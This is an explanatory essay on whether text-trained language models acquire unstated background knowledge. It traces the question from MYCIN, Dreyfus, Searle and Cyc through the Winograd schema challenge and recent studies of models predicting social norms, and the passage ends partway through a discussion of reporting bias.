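# Do language models trained on text acquire background-dependent competence, and how brittle is it?

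## What rule-based systems lacked

Background-dependent competence is the ability to respond correctly to a situation when the right response depends on facts nobody has stated. People have so much of it that they seldom notice it. Someone going to get a car washed takes the car along, and a guest choosing a birthday present avoids a toy the child already owns, though no instruction mentions either point. The background is the unstated practical and social understanding that people use to make sense of a sentence or situation. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the leading approach in artificial intelligence (AI) was to give computers explicit facts and rules, but the resulting programs failed outside narrow fields. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get whatever competence they have from very large amounts of text, without anyone writing down the rules. Philosophers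 and computer scientists disagree about whether these models have acquired the competence that the older programs lacked and how easily it fails, in a debate that began with the rule-based programs.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that holds specialists' knowledge of one field, usually as a long list of if-then rules. One of the best known is MYCIN, a 1970s program for advising physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) uses MYCIN as its main example in examining the weaknesses of such programs. Each of MYCIN's rules has a pattern and an action. If the pattern matches the program's database, MYCIN fills in the particulars, such as the bacterium or the site of infection, and carries out the action. Otherwise, it tries another rule. Rules like these generate all of MYCIN's questions and recommendations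 to the physician.

MYCIN, a rule-based program for treating bacterial infections, worked well within its field. It scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and level with experts on bacterial disease working under the same conditions. A simplified rule for such a program might be to recommend a course of a drug if the patient carries a bacterium that the drug kills. McCarthy's test case was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for whom MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea, the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. A physician using the program would supply the background knowledge that a treatment should keep the patient alive. McCarthy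 concluded that MYCIN did reasonably well provided its user had common sense.

He called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign of having reached their limits. In the mid-1980s two other computer scientists, Douglas Lenat and John Holland, made brittleness a research problem and proposed very different solutions. Lenat thought that expert systems failed at the edge of their field because they had no general knowledge to fall back on, so he wanted to add it. Holland wanted programs to breed and revise their own rules from experience, so that designers would not have to foresee every case. In work on language models, brittleness now means a large, measurable loss of performance after a change that a competent person would handle easily.

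### The regress of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that adding rules would never be enough. He took the central argument of his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. What a sentence means, or what it is sensible to do, depends on the situation.
2. A rule gives the right result only in situations that it fits. A complete set of rules must therefore include further rules for recognising the situation and the intentions of the people in it.
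3. Applying those further rules correctly takes yet more rules, and so on without end.
4. People do manage to talk and act, so at some point they apply a rule without consulting another one.
5. For people, that point comes when the situation makes the right reading obvious. A computer is not in a situation. It can stop only at data that need no interpretation because they mean the same in every context.
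6. The human world does not come apart into data of that kind.
7. Explicit rules therefore cannot supply the whole of sensible action.

Dreyfus did not think the infinite regress settled the matter, though short versions of the argument tend to end there. He granted that a computer reads the holes in a punched card directly, with no rule for reading them, and that AI researchers could hope to build everything else up from there. His argument therefore depends on his claim that the human world does not divide into context-free data, which he supported with examples and a challenge. He wrote that nobody had come up with facts whose relevance stays the same in all situations, but this does not prove that no such facts exist.

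One of Dreyfus's examples is the sentence "The box was in the pen", which the machine-translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky answered that a program could be given enough everyday geometry to get this right. Dreyfus replied that the sizes settle the question only in an ordinary setting. If someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be inside a fountain pen. A program with a table of sizes would still need some way to recognize the setting, because the setting determines how those sizes bear on the sentence.

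The birthday example comes from Eugene Charniak, who wanted a program that could answer questions about a story as well as a four-year-old can. Dreyfus (1998) retold it in the lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*. Penny and Janet go to the store to get presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a kite, but Penny tells her not to get it: "Jack has a kite. He will make you take it back." Going by grammar, "it" should refer to the kite mentioned last, the one Jack already owns, but a child knows that Penny means the new one.

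Programmers could store some of what the story leaves out in a frame, Minsky's name for a data structure that lists what is typical of a thing or an occasion. A birthday-party frame would record that guests bring presents and generally buy them in stores. To get the kite right, the program also needs a rule like "people do not want two of the same thing". It is hard to say where that rule belongs, since it is not specifically about birthdays or toys. It is also false, because people are glad of a second dollar bill, marble or cookie. These exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles or a cookie that is giant, and Dreyfus added that a cookie monster would welcome even the giant cookie. On his account, a programmer can patch each case as it turns up but can never finish.

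Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, would be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited unconvinced readers to multiply these figures by ten. *What Computers Can't Do* treated the number of facts as secondary. A computer might one day hold a very large stock of facts and have clever methods for looking them up, but someone or something would still have to pick out the few that mattered in the situation at hand.

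### The frame problem and Cyc

Researchers who believed in rules had run into a version of this difficulty. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were working out how to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could prove that a plan would succeed. Suppose the plan is to look up someone's phone number and then dial it. The programmer has to state what looking up a number brings about. The programmer also has to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number, because logic alone doesn't rule out that the telephone vanished. With *n* actions and *m* properties that an action might affect, the programmer may have to write about *m* × *n* statements of what does not change. For a hundred actions and a thousand properties, that is a hundred thousand statements, nearly all of them too obvious for anyone to say.

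McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. (Minsky's later frames share only the word.) Logicians have since found compact ways to state that whatever an action does not affect stays as it was. Philosophers use the name for the wider problem of determining which facts matter, or stay the same, in a situation without checking them all. This wider problem is the one that matters for language models. Dreyfus's favourite example was betting on a horse race. The horse's age and record and the choice of jockey are usually enough to consider, but occasionally the result depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner that morning. A programmer can add a frame that brings in such factors when they are relevant. According to *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019), Dreyfus answered that the program would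 then need another frame to recognise when to use that one.

Cyc was the most determined attempt to prove Dreyfus wrong by writing the background knowledge down. Lenat started the project in 1984 to have people record, in a logical language, the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it. The collection grew to millions of statements. Cyc's builders knew that most common-sense statements hold only in some contexts, so they divided the collection into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. Vampires don't exist in the real-world microtheory, for example, but at least one exists in the microtheory for the Dracula novel. This keeps contradictory statements apart, but it raises Dreyfus's question again, because something must select the microtheory that suits each case.

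Lenat's team also tried to write rules for relevance. *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of course notes on Dreyfus's criticism, reports that the attempt failed after more than a thousand rules. This is weak evidence, because it is a single line from the critics' side that doesn't describe the rules or how they failed. The project's history is better evidence. Lenat had expected the program to learn mainly by reading once it had enough hand-written statements, but decades later people were still writing them by hand.

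### Papert's reply, and the story about chess

The fullest early reply from Dreyfus's opponents is a memo by the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert (Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*). It is very rude but often right in its criticism of a report that Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and two articles that followed it.

Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not use context to settle the meanings of words, because the context is itself made up of words whose meanings are unsettled, which would make the process circular. Papert countered with a pair of equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. The value of each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can work out that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Programs of the day already did something similar with pictures. One, by Adolfo Guzman, took line drawings in which each junction of edges was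 ambiguous by itself and combined the junctions to identify the separate solid objects in the scene. Papert called the mistake of declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how it would work the "unthinkable fallacy".

Papert found a second mistake in the racing example. Dreyfus had complained that a machine that leaves out possibly relevant factors will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any human will too, since nobody at the track has thought of everything, and even an intelligent person can overlook the goldenrod. This is a good objection, and it applies to every later test of language models, because a model's error shows a deficit only when compared with how people actually answer the same question.

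Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from a few tiny programs. He argued that a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. He thought intelligence emerges from a great deal of knowledge and from operations on that knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and his emphasis on size now looks far-sighted.

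Papert's equations showed that a program can handle mutual dependence, but not how it could determine what is relevant. Someone solving equations already has them written out, with the unknowns marked. In the kite story, nobody has specified that duplicate presents are one of the unknowns. Papert himself said that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that had to handle speech or text.

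Dreyfus lost at chess in 1967 to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the quarrel also left behind a story that he had earlier said computers could never play good chess. *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) checks this story against his RAND report. The report states that an early chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Journalists later turned this account of one game into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. The report also allows that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which includes chess.

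Dreyfus was partly wrong about chess. He listed it in a table among "uncomputable games" and placed it in a class of activities in which, according to a passage that Papert quotes, significant progress would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort. He reasoned that no machine could search every line of play, which is true, and that experts could never put their feel for a promising move into rules.

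Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, got round the second point. It relied heavily on search, but it also held 700,000 grandmaster games. When the current position had occurred in one of them, the program favoured moves that had gone well from there, and sometimes played one without searching. Martin and Williams think Dreyfus overlooked this possibility. He may have been right that experts cannot state what they know, but the engineers could use a record of what experts had done instead.

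### How developers make a language model

Written text is a record of the same sort, left by nearly everyone on nearly every subject. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two rival projects that took shape in the early 1950s, one using computers to manipulate symbols that represent the world and the other using them to model the brain. Expert systems came from the first project, and language models, which learn from text, came from the second. Language models are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Dreyfus had a separate objection to neural networks, about how they generalise from examples.

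A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it does this across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the tokens that really came next would have had a higher probability. The quantity to be made small is the average of

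−log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the true next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. If the true next word after "Jack has a kite. He will make you take it" is "back", a network that put most of its probability on "back" gets a small penalty, though no one has written a rule about duplicate presents.

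To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text so far and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. After pretraining alone, a model continues any text in any style. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers and then reward answers that human raters or automatic checks approve. Many recent systems are reasoning models, whose training also leads them to write out intermediate steps before answering. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token, so a fact that the question left unstated can appear in the text before the answer does.

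Researchers compare models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. A model that learns from text may have seen those questions, or close copies of them, in its training data. This problem is called contamination, and MYCIN's testers did not have it. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recalls a question by the computer scientist Hector Levesque: could a crocodile run a steeplechase? Its point was that people answer it easily although they have never seen or read about such an event. But the question and discussions of its answer have been in print for years, and a model may have trained on them. A model can still get a contaminated question wrong, but a right answer may only be recall. Jack's kite, a stock example in the field since the 1970s, has the same defect as a test.

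## What background-dependent competence is and how it has been tested

A better test than Jack's kite needs new questions and a definition of background-dependent competence precise enough to establish what would count as passing. This competence is easy to confuse with several things that often accompany it.

Background-dependent competence requires more than a store of commonsense facts like Cyc's. A program can store the fact that people seldom want two of the same thing and still recommend a kite for someone who already has one.

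Background-dependent competence is also different from sensitivity to the surrounding words, which every language model has by design. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", a program can correctly link "it" to the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in print, without using the fact that the faster vehicle does the overtaking.

Bodily skill also involves responding to things nobody has stated, as when a cyclist reacts to a slight lean or a patch of gravel. But the cyclist responds by moving, and someone who can no longer move can still choose a sensible birthday present. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether a system that has never had a body could learn to choose one.

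Finally, experts know a great deal about one field, and MYCIN showed how far a program can get with such knowledge even when it has no entry for death. Masís, in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, repeats a Cold War story from Margaret Boden's history of cognitive science, in which a computer system raised the alarm about a threatening object on the horizon. Someone overrode the computer because the Soviets had not sounded especially hostile lately, which made an attack very unlikely. The object was the rising moon. Judging an attack unlikely required no knowledge of radar, only an ordinary sense of how quarrels between countries develop.

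### Cutting the grass and cutting the cake

The philosopher John Searle produced some of the best examples of how much a sentence leaves to the background. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) examines what they prove. Searle held that "cut" is literal and has the same meaning in "Bill cut the grass" and "Sally cut the cake", yet different actions count as cutting in each case. Someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has not obeyed, and neither has someone who is told to cut a cake and runs a lawnmower over it. In another example, a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes in a restaurant takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the steak to the customer's house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets.

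Searle argued against the view that a sentence's meaning determines the conditions under which it is true, once it is clear who "I" refers to, what time "now" refers to, and so on.

1. Take any sentence, and describe a state of affairs that seems to make it true.
2. The description takes many things for granted.
3. It is possible to imagine an odd setting in which some of those things do not hold. There, the state of affairs may obtain while the sentence is no longer clearly true.
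4. Writing the missing assumptions into the sentence does not help, because there is no definite number of them and the added words depend on further assumptions.
5. The meaning of a sentence therefore does not determine its truth conditions without a background.

The third step uses the example of a firm that slices grass into strips and sells them to people who want a lawn quickly. If an employee of that firm is told to "cut the grass" and mows it, the employee has not followed the instruction.

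The fourth step resembles Dreyfus's regress of rules and has the same weakness, since it generalises from examples. Searle had earlier defended the principle that a speaker can say whatever they can mean. Recanati finds this principle, taken at face value, incompatible with the later argument, though Searle denied any conflict. Recanati also points out that the opposing view underlies formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, which has been strikingly successful. Testing language models requires only the more modest claim that people routinely leave the background unstated and that the right response depends on it.

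Searle's name for what fills the gap is the Background, with a capital letter. He meant a set of mental capacities that are not themselves beliefs or other representations of the world but that make it possible to have any. As *Towards a moderate contextualism about meaning* quotes him, a person who had spelled out every rule and belief in the mind would still need these capacities to interpret them. (The essay itself rejects that claim as false or even absurd.)

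Dreyfus agreed with Searle that the background is not a list of facts, but they disagreed about what it consists of. Searle placed it in the mind, and therefore in the brain, while Dreyfus placed it in the body's trained readiness to respond to a situation. One of Dreyfus's favourite examples was the distance people keep from one another. In Masís's version, a parent in a bank queue notices that a child is standing too close to somebody and moves the child, without consulting any rule or measurement. Dreyfus thought that people who adjust their distance in this way are easing a tension and need not intend to do so. Searle replied that they do it intentionally, even without planning or noticing it, because it is nothing like an involuntary movement such as a contraction of the gut.

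Dreyfus also believed that nobody can make the background explicit, because it works only while it goes unnoticed. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* (2025) objects that wordless bodily coping alone could never support communication in language, and recalls a related objection by the sociologist Harry Collins, who emphasises socialisation rather than the body. Dreyfus's account gives little reason to expect a machine without a body to acquire the background, while Collins's leaves more room for it to learn from what people say.

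### When the answer should change

Searle's examples suggest a way to measure background-dependent competence without settling this dispute. The right way to obey "cut the grass" may change with the background. A system with this competence should therefore change its response when, and only when, a relevant unstated fact changes.

A language model has only the text to go on, so the experimenter must change a detail from which a reader would infer the new fact, without stating that fact. Suppose a man asks a model what tool to bring because his sister wants him to cut the grass before her customers arrive. If he mentions that she runs a guest house, he needs a lawnmower. If he mentions that she sells turf, he needs a tool that lifts the grass in strips. Adding that the guest house owner has just turned forty doesn't change the answer. A model can therefore fail by recommending a lawnmower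 for the turf seller, which ignores a relevant change, or by no longer recommending one for the guest house once the birthday is mentioned, which responds to an irrelevant change.

This criterion concerns behaviour, so a model could meet it without Searle's mental capacities or Dreyfus's bodily ones. On a familiar question, a model could also meet it by recalling the answer. A fair test therefore needs many new questions and, given Papert's point about the racetrack, a record of how people answer the same questions.

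### The Winograd schema

Computer scientists were writing questions of this form long before language models could answer them. In his doctoral thesis of 1972, Terry Winograd gave the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers work out who "they" are from what they know about councils, demonstrations and reasons for refusing a permit.

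Hector Levesque, who also asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, proposed using such sentences to test machine intelligence, and developed the test with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, recounts the test's history. A Winograd schema is a minimal pair, meaning two questions that differ by one small edit which reverses the right answer. The most famous example uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the question "What is too large?" The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small" in both, the answer is the suitcase. Neither version of the sentence states that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

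Levesque excluded pairs that a program could solve from the meanings of single words. For example, he rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", paired with a version that replaces "pregnant" with "carcinogenic", because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. He also excluded pairs like the one about the racecar, which a program could solve by counting how often words occur together.

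The designers expected the pairing to make any remaining superficial clues useless. A test would use one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Any clue that does not involve the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. For example, a program that always chooses the nearest noun has an expected score of 50%, while people score about 95%.

Some colleagues doubted from the start that success would mean much. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find ultra-clever brute-force techniques for the contest without addressing the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could solve it, given the resources. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions. In May 2019, a system by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached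 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences. By November another team had reached 90.1%. Both systems were models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, then trained further on pronoun questions of the same type.

### Why the pass proved less than expected

Some of the sentences broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired. In text, repairs are associated with roofs rather than trees. According to Kocijan and colleagues, an earlier study found 37 such sentences among the 273. That is too few to explain a score of 90%, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average about 57%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance scored almost exactly that in 2018.

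A system could still use statistics to resolve the schemas. The designers had in mind the crude statistics of 2011, such as the number of Google results for a phrase, a measure that Kocijan and colleagues now call much too simple. A language model processes the changed word together with every other word in the sentence, so it can use clues that involve the changed word, and the pairing doesn't rule these out.

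Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that the apparent progress came from lax scoring, from clues that remained in the questions despite efforts to remove them, and from knowledge that had leaked in through the large training sets. Kocijan and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly once Elazar's team corrected for all three problems. One way to tighten the scoring is to give a point only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. A model that ignores the changed word then scores zero instead of 50%, and one that guesses at random gets about 25%. A model that gets 90% of single sentences right gets between 80% and 90% of pairs right, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same pair. Paired scoring also fits the behavioural criterion better, because it tests whether the answer changes when it should.

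WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 problems that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released in 2019, was designed to avoid the clues from the start. Paid online workers wrote the sentences, and an algorithm excluded questions from the test set if simple statistics gave away the answer. The best model scored 79.1% on it, compared with 94% for people, though the same team had got the 90.1% on Levesque's original sentences. Kocijan and colleagues complain that WinoGrande's schemas are often flawed and fall far short of the original guidelines. Flawed questions may explain part of the model's shortfall, but people's high score suggests that they don't explain most of it.

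All these figures come from models older than ChatGPT and no longer describe what the best systems can do, but the doubts about the test itself are less dated. Davis put the schemas on the web, so any recent model may have trained on them. Models that pick the right noun have often failed to pick the right explanation for it. A hundred or so schemas also cannot cover the many areas of life in which people use common sense. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a system has commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence.

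Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun went further in 2023. They argued that working out what a pronoun refers to tests competence in language, and that it had looked like a test of common sense only to people who thought of understanding a sentence as looking things up in a separate body of knowledge about the world. They doubted that any purely linguistic test could show much about common sense. This seems too strong, because a reader who knows which object has to be smaller for the trophy to fit knows something about trophies and suitcases, however they learned it. But single sentences test only a small part of that knowledge, and the 2019 models had also been trained on similar sentences.

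### Predicting what people find appropriate

The best evidence in the models' favour comes from questions that no rulebook answers, such as how appropriate it is to laugh at a job interview or cry on a bus. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. They used ratings from 555 people in the United States, each of whom had judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked language models to estimate each scenario's average rating five times, and measured how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the averages.

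GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 human participants. The participants could answer only in whole numbers, so rounding the model's answers makes the comparison fairer. With rounding, it still beat 553 of them. Three models from later in 2025 did nearly as well with rounded answers: Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%. The researchers gave the models no example ratings, so the models must have got their sense of what Americans find appropriate from training.

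The comparison favors the models because the people were asked for their own opinions, not for an estimate of the average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a judgment of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared standard, but a person who doesn't mind belching on the bus may know that other people mind it. A 2026 follow-up from the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, addressed this by comparing six models with estimates from 320 people on the same scenarios. The models again did better than most of the people, so the difference in tasks cannot explain the whole result.

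People rated reading in church 6.4 out of 9, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 2.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants thought of hymns and scripture, and that the models treated reading as a solitary and perhaps rude thing to do during a service. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0, and all four models put it below 2. People usually disapprove of mumbling, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. If these explanations are right, the models applied a behaviour's usual value in a situation that changes it, which is the error the behavioural criterion is meant to detect. The explanations are guesses, though, because nobody asked the participants what they had pictured. The models also tended to err in the same direction (correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60), so asking a second model is a poor check on the first.

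Knowing a norm includes knowing how people react when somebody breaks it, and there the models are less accurate. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' and people's predictions of the emotions and actions that follow a violation. It reports that open-weight models overpredicted observers' anger by up to 27% and their disgust by up to 16%. Closed models were closer to people in predicting the violator's shame and guilt, but they overpredicted contempt from strangers and slight acquaintances. Overall, the models predicted more punishment and intervention than people did.

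### The same behaviour in ninety societies

A stricter test keeps the behaviour and the situation fixed but changes the country, which changes many of the unstated facts. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations). They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

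They first checked whether the models' estimates varied enough from one society to another. For each scenario, they divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's estimates varied as much between societies as the survey averages did. The four models' average ratios ranged from 0.43 to 0.49, so their estimates varied too little. Within a single society, however, the models' ratings varied more than the survey's across scenarios with different behaviours and situations, so the models did not have a general tendency to give similar ratings.

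Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether the models knew which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. The correlation between a model's estimates and the survey across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, and correcting for noise in the data raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The correlation varied widely between behaviours. For GPT-5 it was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that people call vulgar, perhaps because writers discuss cultural differences over kissing more openly than differences over chatting. The researchers treat this explanation as provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

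Asking in the local language helped a little, but not with Algeria and Saudi Arabia. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in both countries, and none of the models reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was the second-closest match.

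The survey samples do not represent whole populations, and on average 70% of the respondents in a society were students. But in the 54 societies with enough students to check, the students' ratings matched those of the full sample almost perfectly, and telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings barely improved its accuracy. The models could also have scored low because the prompts did not bring out everything they know about these societies, a possibility Eriksson and colleagues say their data cannot rule out. Either way, the near-perfect American results do not extend to the rest of the world.

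### Knowing the facts and using them

Levesque came to think that tests of commonsense knowledge miss the main point. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to achieve ordinary practical goals. By this definition, knowing even a vast number of commonsense facts is not enough to have common sense. Someone who tells a friend to use a little common sense is not asking for a fact. Brachman and Levesque imagine a quiz show with obvious questions, such as whether a wheelbarrow or a grizzly bear weighs more, and remark that a contestant could win without having common sense.

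Brachman and Levesque direct the criticism mainly at Cyc and its relatives, which they compare to calculators. A person picks the facts and the question, and the program returns a conclusion in which it has no stake. The person has already done the part that takes common sense, noticing that the matter is worth thinking about. They believe that people get through most of the day on routine and call on common sense when something unexpected interrupts it. People then have to find the relevant past experience quickly, try it, and decide whether to give up and think harder. Brachman and Levesque wanted research on how a system with its own goals and history could do all of this together.

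Their paper predates ChatGPT, and its claim that no AI system has ever shown much general common sense needs newer evidence. The calculator comparison also fits today's models less well than it fit Cyc, since nobody selects the facts for them. The distinction between having knowledge and using it still applies to the norm studies. Strimling's team asked the models outright how appropriate each behaviour was, so the models never had to identify a relevant norm themselves. A model might rate reading or mumbling correctly and still fail to use that rating when planning someone's evening out. To test this, an experimenter has to give the model a practical goal without pointing out the fact that matters, as the car wash question does.

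## Whether text alone can convey the background

A model can use the background to pursue a practical goal only if it acquired that background in training. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that a model could never acquire it from text. The opposing argument starts with the chess computer that beat Kasparov.

### The route that Dreyfus left out

Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's pessimism about chess as an argument by elimination. Dreyfus had ruled out both searching every line of play and writing down experts' feel for a promising move, which left only a mathematical shortcut. In Nim, a game of taking matchsticks from rows, a short calculation finds the winning move. Chess has no such shortcut, so on this reasoning it is not computable in practice.

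The weak point of this argument is its list of options. Deep Blue's designers added another, a store of grandmaster games they called the extended book. When a grandmaster had played a move from the current position, the program rated that move with a weighted formula based on how the earlier game had ended, how often players had chosen the move, how highly those players ranked and whether annotators had marked it. Nobody had to explain why the move was good. Martin and Williams describe the stored games as a sediment of human intelligence, because each preserves skill the player used but couldn't explain. They think ChatGPT draws on human writing in much the same way, and they half-seriously call the extended book an early large language model.

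The comparison works for their main point, which is that a machine can benefit from know-how that nobody has turned into rules. But a chess position contains nearly everything that a good move depends on, whereas most of the situation in which someone wrote or spoke a sentence is missing from the text. "Cut the grass" looks the same whether the speaker runs a guest house or sells turf. Records of chess games also include the result, while most written advice doesn't include whether it worked.

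The biggest difference between Deep Blue and a language model is that Deep Blue used the extended book only when the position matched a stored one exactly, and otherwise it searched. Almost any question longer than a few words is new, so a language model has to treat it like something similar but not identical in its training text. Deep Blue's success gives no reason to expect the model to pick the right resemblance.

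Dreyfus had also noticed this route by the time he wrote about neural networks. In 1986 he and his brother suggested that the brain might store holograms of past situations together with the responses that had worked, an idea he later called vague and implausible. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), they considered machines that would store tens of thousands of an expert's cases and reuse the most similar ones. They rejected this because it doesn't settle how to measure similarity, or what to do when similar cases suggest different responses. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he granted that a network trained on examples captures the intelligence of the person who chose them, but objected that it cannot detect when its lessons have stopped applying. His example was the 1973 oil crisis, after which even the human trainer might not have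 known the right responses. The charge that he overlooked this route therefore fits his work of the 1960s and 1970s better than his later work.

### Tacit knowledge

Deep Blue could look up its games, but a language model has only its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. It is not obvious that numbers can be knowledge. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that they can amount to tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

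Cyc had explicit knowledge, because it held written rules and consulted them. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule. A program that always tells cats from dogs conforms to a rule about the shape of their ears and equally to a rule about the shape of their pupils, and its correct answers don't reveal which feature it uses. Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The rule is not written anywhere in the system, but some part of the system does the rule's work. Davies set three conditions for it:

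- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs are about something, as sentences are.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where many inputs call for the same output for the same reason, a single internal mechanism produces it. All questions about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, however worded, go through that mechanism, instead of each wording having its own memorised answer.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs share some property inside the system, and this property sets the mechanism going.

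Davies thought neural networks failed the condition of syntactic structure. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no identical property that could trigger a common mechanism. A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. Budding replies that this closeness is enough to meet the condition if it leads to the same processing.

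Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer to a factual prompt, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the answer back. Next they changed the weights in those parts so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new answer carried over to other wordings of the prompt, and most unrelated facts stayed as they were. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, only the edited sentence should have changed.

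Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or changed unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not find where a fact is stored. Philosophers also dispute whether such states count as knowledge.

People often write down where the Eiffel Tower is, so the experiment shows little about how a model handles what they leave out. For Jack's kite, a single mechanism would have to make a model advise against a second kite and a second copy of the same book, but not against a second marble. If Budding is right, a network can hold a rule that no programmer gave it, but it still has to get the rule from somewhere.

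### What people leave unwritten

People write for readers who share their background, so they leave out what those readers already know. A model trained only on text should therefore learn least about what is most widely known. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this problem reporting bias in 2013. In the large collection of text they examined, "murdered" appeared more than ten times as often as "exhaled". A program that used these counts to estimate how often events happen would wrongly rank murder as more common than exhaling.

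In 2021, Cory Paik and colleagues looked for the same distortion in language models. Writers have more reason to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow, so text can misrepresent the usual colours of objects. The researchers asked people about the colours of 521 common objects, then compared their answers with the colours associated with those objects in text and the colours that models predicted. The models' predictions were closer to the text than to the people's answers.

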